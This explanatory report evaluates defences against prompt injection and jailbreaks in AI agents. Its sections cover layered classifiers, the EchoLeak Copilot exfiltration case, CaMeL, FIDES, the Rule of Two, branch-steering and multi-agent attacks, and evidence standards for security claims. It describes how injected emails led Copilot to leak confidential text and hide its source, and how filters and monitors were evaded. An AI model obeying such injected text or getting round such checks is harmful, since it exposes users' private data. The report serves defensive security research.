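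The table shows what paid attackers achieved against four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The amount of computation is relative to the first row.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
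| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The single exchange classifier had fewer flaws per attempt than the two separate classifiers, which is limited evidence that two layers can be worse than one that has all the information. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four flaws, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced.

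The last two systems use layers mainly to save money. A cheap first check screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. An attack that the first check misses never reaches the classifier, so Anthropic set the check to flag far more than it would need to block. In the newest system, it sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier.

The newest system combines two checks. The one that needs less computation is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The other is a classifier that reads the text itself. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this difference makes the two fail on different attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, the probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. The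 probe and a text classifier together also missed fewer attacks than two text classifiers together. The argument for layers depends on this kind of evidence, but the test was static, and the researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same data they tested on.

The newest system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, and no participant found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks. However, participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the third system, and experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner is therefore weak evidence of security against attackers with more skill or better tools.

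### Detecting misuse and responding to it

A layer can be useful without blocking an attack. Anthropic's safeguards plan combines classifiers that act immediately with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another such check, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

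These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. They also cannot show that the new layer adds anything, since a perfect copy of the stronger classifier would score 100%. The better evidence is that, since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The method might still share a weakness with the model it checks, because an input that misleads Claude when it writes an answer might also mislead Claude when it assesses that answer.

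A separate classifier can also make it easier to respond to a new attack. In June 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had quickly bypassed Claude Fable 5's guardrails against cyberattacks. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a hacker's published results did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government responded to their report with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic then released Fable 5 with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only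 that technique, not attacks designed to evade the new classifier. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

Layers of defence can also fail because nobody switches them on. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were inactive for these contractor chats over 11 months. Test results for a classifier do not apply to traffic it does not screen.

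### How much a second layer slows an attacker

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several guardrails, and conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the underlying problem. They paired each external defence with MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows what the training adds. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the search attack succeeded and, in brackets, the median number of attempts it needed to succeed.

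| External defence | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| PromptGuard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Protect AI's detector | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |

The training hardly changed how often the attack eventually succeeded, except with MELON, but it at least doubled the typical number of attempts in every row. That number rose from 14 with no defence to 93 with MetaSecAlign and PIGuard.

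The extra attempts help the defender only if the attacker must make them on the real assistant rather than a copy. The extra layer can also make the assistant less useful. MetaSecAlign completed 73% of ordinary tasks without a filter and 38% with the PIGuard filter.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded as CVE-2025-32711, mentioned earlier. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, Copilot could leak confidential text to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

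The security company Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak flaw. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), by the company's researcher Itay Ravia, lists the protections that the attack got past.

| Protection | What it relies on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | A trained model's judgement | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
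| Removal of external links from answers | A rule in code | The rule did not cover every way of writing a link |
| List of sites from which the browser may load images | A rule in code | An approved Microsoft service could pass the request on |
| References to the sources of an answer | Copilot's output | The email persuaded Copilot not to mention it |

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

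SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes Microsoft as saying that attackers had not exploited the flaw, and Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The case shows that the layers of defence could fail together, but not how often attackers get past them.

The protections made the researchers work harder. The first version of their attack required the employee to click on a link. They then found a way to use images instead, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The final version required neither a click nor an accepted invitation. The researchers could study each obstacle separately, so they didn't have to solve them all at once.

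These layers differed in kind and had different weaknesses, but one email could exploit all of them. A complete rule against external links and images would have blocked this route even after the classifier failed. Microsoft can close a gap in such a rule by changing the code, but the gap in the classifier is harder to close. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect.

Reddy and Gujral conclude that developers need better layers of defence. One of their suggestions is to put tags around external text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This is a form of Spotlighting, which adaptive attacks have broken, so it would be a weak replacement for the missing rule. They also recommend stricter control over which data the model can combine and where its output can go, which would help even if the model followed the instructions in the email.

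Other products had the same problem as Copilot. Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. Microsoft has also fixed other Copilot flaws that could disclose information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes one from October 2025 as critical but not exploited.

### When "use several layers" is sound advice

For the email assistant, two classifiers that read incoming mail are layers of the same kind. A single ordinary-sounding request may get past both, even if the classifiers come from different companies. A warning in the system prompt adds little against such a request, because it also depends on a model detecting that something is wrong. The combination can still be worth using if it is cheap and the main concern is casual attackers using familiar tricks.

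Wording that fools a classifier cannot make the address-book rule described earlier accept an outside address, so the two defences fail for different reasons. Requiring the user to approve each message adds another check, but the user and the model may fail together. An email that persuades the model that a colleague urgently needs the profit forecast might also persuade the user.

Microsoft's guidance to customers lists ten measures. Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, monitoring for departures from the agent's plan, and "critic agents" that audit its inputs and outputs all try to recognise or resist an attack. A developer could adopt these four and truthfully report four layers of defence without limiting what the assistant can do. Removing unnecessary privileges, another of the ten, would limit the damage when all four fail.

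Advice to "use several layers" is sound when the guidance explains what each layer still protects after the others have failed. If the guidance also claims that the layers make successful attacks rare, it should cite a test of the whole combination by attackers who tried to defeat all of it. If it claims that the layers give the defender time, someone has to watch the alerts and be able to stop the assistant.

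Without such details, readers can mistake the advice to layer defences for a security claim that nobody has made or tested. A vendor may say that its filter is "one layer of defence" without saying how many attacks it stops, and leave the customer to assume that other layers will catch the rest. If every vendor does this, the customer may have five products and no evidence about what happens when one email gets past all of them. If an assistant can send confidential figures to strangers, at least one layer has to prevent it from doing so even when an attack gets past the model and every filter.

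## Guarantees that come from limiting what the system can do

When a layer limits what the assistant can do, the developer can claim that a fooled model cannot take particular actions, rather than that the model will not be fooled. This claim is mostly about ordinary software, so the developer can turn it into a guarantee with a stated attacker, security property and assumptions. OWASP's 2026 advice to build safety into the system around the model is based on the same idea.

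### Fewer privileges and human approval

The simplest limit is least privilege, such as allowing an email assistant only to read mail. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it could do at its user's request. A developer should therefore judge the assistant by the worst anyone could do with its tools.

An agent's access is often broader than its developer intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. An email assistant that logs in with all the user's rights can delete the whole inbox, even if its developer only wanted it to summarize messages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "find", a standard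 file-search command that can also run programs on the files it finds, and recommends replacing it with a tool that can only search.

When a task does require sending mail, developers often ask the user to approve each message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine this approach for a similar assistant. Reviewing a draft is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface. Developers may be tempted to skip the review for messages within the company, but an attacker might want to send one, for example to ask a colleague to approve a risky change. Even an attentive user can miss stolen data hidden in invisible characters.

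These are arguments, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not measure how often users miss an attack. At least anecdotally, even experts can miss one. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. An approval step can therefore guarantee that the user clicked, but not that they understood the message.

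### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan the work and another read untrusted text.

Suppose the user tells the email assistant, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him the profit forecast." An attacker wrote that last email. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

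1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it, fetches the forecast and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To find the address, it passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools and can only return an answer.
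3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address keeps its label, which shows that it came from the email, wherever the program uses it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy lets mail go only to trusted recipients and this address is not one of them, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

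An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model cannot send anything. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. Willison's original design did not protect against this. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding the flaw, which they address with the labels and policies.

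### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent makes only tool calls provided for in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that the system enforces its policy on every tool call.

Written out in full, the guarantee is that attackers who control what the tools return cannot add a tool call to the plan or get one past the policy, whatever they write and however often they try. The probability of failure is zero, provided that several assumptions hold:

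| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The request and the tool descriptions contain no text from an attacker | A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request shows it to the planning model |
| Data has the right label when it enters the system | The policy may treat the attacker's address as trusted |
| The interpreter has no bugs, and every tool call goes through it | A call may escape the check |
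| The policy matches what the user wants | The interpreter correctly applies a rule that permits harm |

Even if all four hold, the property is narrow. If the user asks for a summary, a malicious email can make the quarantined model write a false one, which the assistant will display. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such harms from their goals.

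They also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak. In a simple case, an agent's plan might have it visit a website only if a confidential email mentions a merger. The site's owner could then learn about the merger from the visit, even though the agent never sent the email to anyone.

The policy can also pass a decision to a user who approves it without reading. In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues write that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved". They mention the work of writing and maintaining policies, and the fatigue of users who have to approve many actions.

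CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also combines labels with policies. CaMeL writes the whole plan in advance, while FIDES decides one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables, which the planning model can pass on without reading. If the model does read untrusted text, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy can block any consequential action.

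This lets FIDES handle some tasks in which the next step depends on an email. For example, a user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. The planning model receives that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. A malicious email can still cause a false "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

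Costa and colleagues prove that their labelling method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two sets of stored data that look the same to an attacker but may contain different secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the agent's steps on the data. The property is

if d₁ and d₂ look the same, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same.

The secrets do not flow directly into anything the attacker can see. The proof covers only runs in which the agent takes the same steps, so it does not rule out leaks through the choice of steps or through timing.

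The FIDES paper also reports a test on AgentDojo, in which 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. But the paper labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. In practice, a developer has to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

The protection also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody attacked it:

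| Agent | Email, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer developers six general designs. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

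| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can do little |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an email that the agent sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that one document |
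| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Put false or confidential content into the text |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the system derived from the prompt earlier |

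"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" calls its agents' resistance to prompt injection "provable", but supports this with arguments about each design rather than formal proofs or measurements. The arguments are easy to check because the designs are simple, and the paper lists which attacks remain possible in each of its ten case studies. It also advises developers to combine design patterns.

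Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. The email assistant has all three. Its developer could limit it to mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or restrict where it can send messages.

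The rule is easy to remember and protects well against data theft, but less well against other harms. An agent without private data can still send spam to thousands of people, and an attacker may have taken over a trusted friend's account. Meta says that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of risks when followed. This claim is reasonable if the developer removes a tool, but too strong if the developer relies on user approval, because Meta warns that users may confirm blindly.

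### When the guarantee holds and the attack succeeds

CaMeL's guarantee can easily fail to cover a larger system, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in 2026 with a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database that contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent had the data summarised and passed the result to a third agent in an ordinary message. The third agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

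They prove that this weakness affects any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, if agents can pass on what their tools return. Such a system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it individually. In their benchmark, however, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against such systems on average, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded on three of the five models. A developer who relied on measurements alone could easily have missed the flaw. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

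In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They had the planning model write a plan with a branch for each situation that might arise, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can place an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it. They call this branch steering, because the attacker adds nothing to the plan but influences which branch the agent follows. Policies are hard to apply to these agents because the same click can close a window or confirm a payment.

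In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), branch steering attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against an agent based on CaMeL that had no data policies. The attacks did not violate control-flow integrity, but it provided almost no protection against them.

Zingrillo and colleagues' own design, COBRA, also checks the network requests that clicks trigger, using limits set in advance for each branch. It blocked every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. On four benchmarks by other researchers, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. They note that the protection depends on whether the limits accurately reflect what the user authorised.

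### An output check that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study, tested a much simpler limit. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access code, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking model tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and building on its most successful attempts. It made more than 20,000 attacks in total on nine configurations.

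Each measure that relied on a model eventually failed when used alone. A filter on the user's messages, which combined fixed patterns with a model, lasted 39 rounds before the attacker got nearly everything. A form of the sandwich defence lasted longest, at 277 rounds. The two configurations with an output check in application code leaked nothing in a reported 15,000 attacks. The tests are described as six runs of 5,000 attacks each, or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may apply to each configuration.

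The output check blocked any reply that contained pieces of the system prompt. The researchers detected leaks in much the same way, by searching replies for the secrets and other text from the system prompt. A reply that passed the check would therefore almost never count as a leak, however many attacks they ran. Both the check and the scoring could have missed a code that the model spelled out letter by letter or encoded in base64, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

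If its code is correct, the check guarantees that no reply contains a listed secret in its original form. This is useful for access codes, although the researchers' advice to keep such codes out of prompts altogether is better. The check would do little for the email assistant, because the profit forecast is not a fixed string and the assistant sometimes has to send it to the right person. The study did not cover injections in documents, harmful tool calls or how many harmless replies the check blocks.

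The result for models is also less uniform than the summary suggests. When the researchers combined all the other defences without the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30. The paper says at one point that the attacker achieved "complete disclosure across all nine configurations tested", which contradicts its own results. Most of its researchers work for Swept AI, a testing company whose product the paper recommends.

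### How "secure by design" becomes an overclaim

Summaries of designs with real guarantees can omit the conditions those guarantees depend on, just as summaries of filters do. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), rightly distinguishes FIDES from system prompts that only ask the model to behave. But the headline is true only if developers label their data correctly and write suitable policies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that the deployed version treats unlabeled data as trusted. One forgotten label could therefore let an attack through even if the code has no errors.

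In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, an article for the security company Evoke, Rebholz reports that FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the basic agent and concludes that it made the agent "more secure AND performant". But in that comparison, Costa and colleagues held the basic agent to the same policies as FIDES. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent.

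Rebholz also points out that if FIDES copies a malicious description from an email into the user's calendar, the assistant may later treat the calendar entry as trusted. The formal model prevents this because the text keeps its label when it is stored, but a real calendar would have to store the label too, and many probably do not.

Some accounts of the Rule of Two also present it as a stronger guarantee than Meta does. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says that an agent that follows it can still fail. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar rule more accurately, as a way to make attacks less catastrophic if the labels are right and the system enforces the separation.

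Researchers have also tested these designs mostly with fixed attacks. A correct proof still holds when the attacker adapts, but a determined attacker will look for places where its assumptions fail, such as a wrong label, a policy that allows too much or a tired user. A good test would therefore need to cover the installed system, including its policies and the people who approve its actions.

### The cost in usefulness

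These designs make agents less useful. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%, averaged over the four areas in the table above. Foerster and colleagues' computer-use agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. In the small test of Progent described earlier, the rules that reduced attacks also lowered task completion under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

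CaMeL seems to reduce task success less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Strong models may also need less protection, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the same researchers' benchmark without CaMeL. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading the result as general robustness.

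The loss of usefulness depends even more on the task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent's next action depends on what it reads. This was true of 5% of the tasks involving email, calendars and files, but of more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect that an email assistant can usually settle its plan in advance without losing much usefulness. For such an assistant, the loss is a fairly weak objection, especially since some filters that offer no guarantee also halve the number of completed tasks.

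The objection is much stronger for an agent that has to read a bill and pay it. The user has asked the agent to act on a stranger's text, so a policy that blocks all such actions also blocks the task. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a compromise, letting the quarantined model pass on only restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a list. This keeps instructions away from the planning model, but the number on the bill may still be false. The company could let the agent pay only known suppliers up to a fixed amount and have an employee check everything else. This would guarantee a maximum loss, but not that each bill is genuine.

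## What evidence should be required before deployment

A rule in code can limit the damage an attack can do, but most security claims concern models and filters, which developers can judge only by how well somebody has tested them. A vendor who has tried 50 known attacks and a vendor who has paid experts to break the product can both write that it "blocks prompt injections". Readers would be better served if each kind of evidence allowed a vendor or guide to make only one kind of claim.

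### A scale of evidence

The percentages in this table are invented.

| Evidence | What a vendor or guide may write | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| No test | "We suggest this measure because…", followed by the reasoning | Any statement about how well the measure works |
| Static test | "It stopped 97% of these 500 known attacks" | That it resists attackers who know about it |
| Generic automated attack | "This published attack program succeeded in 5% of scenarios with this budget" | "Robust to adaptive attacks" |
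| Adaptive automated attack | "A program that we tuned against this defence succeeded in 20% of scenarios" | That people would do no better |
| Adaptive human experts who know the design | "Eight experts who had the full design succeeded in 4% of scenarios" | That nobody else can break it |
| Independent repetition | "A team with no stake in the result repeated the test and found…" | That the result holds for other versions or uses |
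| Proof under stated assumptions | "No email can cause this action, provided that…" | Anything about other kinds of harm |

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much results depend on the choice of test. CAISI tested agents based on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Experts from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack scenarios, although they had not been designed for them. A vendor with only the 11% result could have reported it truthfully, but it would not have justified a claim that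 the model was secure against hijacking.

Generic automated attacks have their own row because readers can easily mistake them for adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that researchers often run a program from earlier work, such as GCG, without adapting it to the defence. A failed run is also weak evidence for the defence unless the same program succeeds against the undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Test results should therefore be stated in the past tense, as in "the attack succeeded in 4% of scenarios". "The filter blocks 96% of attacks" is a prediction about how the filter will perform against other attackers.

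Independent testers can repeat any of the tests. This adds a great deal because people who propose a defence have little reason to keep attacking it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that new mitigations often look very powerful until somebody tries an unforeseen type of attack. But repeating a weak test does not make it stronger, so a buyer still has no evidence about adaptive attackers even if ten companies have repeated a static test.

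A proof is the strongest evidence, but only for the property it covers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and nothing else if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine whether a given output is allowed. "Every recipient is in the address book" is decidable, but "This program will never delete a file" is not, because no general method can predict what every program will do. For an undecidable policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A vendor who offers a proof for such a policy should therefore say which permitted outputs the product blocks.

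Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a related argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem to derive limits on guardrails. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a proof of this kind as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. These theorems rule out some promises of perfect security, but they give no estimate of how often a real attacker will get past a particular filter, so they cannot replace testing.

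### A complete claim in one paragraph

A claim about a tested defence can fit into one paragraph and still include everything a buyer needs to judge it. For an imaginary product called MailHelper, it might read:

> In November 2026, we tested whether an outsider's email could make MailHelper 3.2 send a confidential figure to an address outside the company. MailHelper ran on the model version of 1 November, with its filter at the medium setting. Eight hired experts had the full design and a working copy, and could make up to 200 attempts in each of 300 scenarios. They succeeded in 12 scenarios (4%; 95% interval 2–7%), and we checked each success by hand. The filter withheld 60 of 20,000 ordinary emails (0.3%). Most of the successful emails were disguised as routine requests from a colleague. We did not test text in images, or attackers who control a colleague's account.

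The paragraph names the model version because the same defence can work very differently on different models. Dhouib and colleagues tested Spotlighting on three open models with AgentDojo's fixed attacks. It reduced the attack success rate from 5.8% to 0.9% on Qwen3.8-27B, but hardly changed it on Nemotron (11.7% and 11.4%). On Gemma 4 12B, the rate rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. The date also matters because companies often update closed models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*).

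Checking successful attacks by hand guards against errors by an automatic judge. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence contains the same judge that the testers use and rejects whatever the judge considers unsafe, so it would get a perfect score by definition. The testers should also check a sample of the failed attacks, because an attack that fools the model may fool the judge too.

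A false positive rate is suitable for a filter, but training a model to resist injections can impair ordinary work in other ways. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password. Before defensive training, the model finds the verification code with its tools and finishes the task. After the training, it stops and asks the user for the code, although its instructions are to complete the task alone. Anyone making a security claim about such a model should report how many ordinary tasks it completes with and without the training.

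Two of the vendors' claims quoted earlier can be rewritten in this form, using published results. Microsoft's statement that Spotlighting cut attack success "from over 50% to below 2%" would become:

In experiments published in 2024, Microsoft researchers tested two forms of a defence called Spotlighting. They put one simple kind of injected instruction into 1,000 artificial documents and had the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo summarise them, with one attempt per document and no attempt to adapt the attacks to the defence. Putting a special character between the words reduced the attacks' success rate from 50–60% to 3.1% (95% interval 2.2–4.4%), with no loss on ordinary language tasks. Encoding the documents reduced it to 0.0% but made the model much worse at such tasks. In 2025, other researchers optimised their attacks against Spotlighting and succeeded in more than 95% of scenarios.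 None of these experiments tested the version of Spotlighting in Prompt Shields.

Google's statement that Model Armor "identifies and blocks" sophisticated techniques would become:

In 2025, researchers from several companies and universities, including Google DeepMind, tested the Model Armor filter with an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A fixed attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Model Armor and 30% without it. A search program that saw the filter's confidence score and had up to 800 attempts per scenario succeeded in 90% (95% interval 81–95%). The agent completed 59% of ordinary tasks with Model Armor and 74% without it. Model Armor does not decode base64 or consider earlier messages. Newer versions and other settings may perform differently.

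Neither company is likely to put these paragraphs on a product page, but each could replace them with a better result by publishing a new test of its current product.

### Two versions of the email assistant

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose that a company expects ten serious attempts a year to steal a profit forecast through its email assistant, and that each attempt may involve many emails. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the attacker fools the assistant, and *q* the share of those in which the forecast actually reaches the attacker. If a leak costs $200,000, then

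expected loss per year = 10 × *p* × *q* × $200,000 = $2,000,000 × *p* × *q*.

One version of the assistant only writes drafts and saves $150,000 of staff time a year. Users miss the problem in 5% of harmful drafts and send them, so *q* is 0.05. The other sends mail unattended and saves $250,000 a year. No person checks its messages, so *q* is 1.

The company could also add a rule in code that lets the unattended version send only to addresses in the user's address book. Users would then have to write to new contacts themselves, which would reduce the saving to $230,000. The worst an attacker could normally do is get the forecast sent to the wrong contact, which would cost $5,000. All these figures are invented, including the success rates of 2% in a static test and 60% in an adaptive one.

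| Yearly saving minus expected loss | *p* = 2% (static test) | *p* = 60% (adaptive test) | *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | $148,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Sends unattended to anyone | $210,000 | −$950,000 | −$1,750,000 |
| Sends unattended to the address book | $229,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 |

If the company had to choose between letting the assistant draft and letting it send to anyone, better evidence would change its decision. On the static result alone, it would choose sending and expect to gain $62,000 a year compared with drafting. If the adaptive result is closer to the truth, that choice would cost it over $1 million a year, so a $50,000 adaptive test would be well worth the price.

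*p* must be below about 5.3% for sending to anyone to be better than drafting. MailHelper's measured rate of 4% meets this condition, but the interval reaches 7%, so a cautious company would ask for a larger test or keep to drafts. The company would not see this reason for caution if the vendor published only the 4% figure.

For the drafting version, further tests of the model would not change the decision, because the expected benefit stays positive even if every attack fools the model. The company should find out how attentive its users are. If they sent half of the harmful drafts, the version would lose $450,000 a year at a *p* of 60%. At the same *p*, it would break even if they sent one in eight. The company could measure how often users send harmful drafts cheaply, by mixing some into a trial with a safeguard that prevents any from actually being sent.

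The address-book rule helps more than either test. With it, the assistant saves more than it loses at every value of *p*, and letting it send to anyone is better only if *p* is below about 1%. Testers would need about 300 suitable scenarios without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that *p* is that low. OpenAI reported that attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios after only 15 attempts each, which is well above 1%, though the tasks were different.

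The rule's advantage depends on its assumptions. Suppose that in one of the ten attempts, the attacker has taken over the account of somebody in the address book. A leak through that account would cost the full $200,000, so at a *p* of 60% the limited version would be worth $83,000 a year, slightly less than drafting. The choice between them would again depend on *p*.

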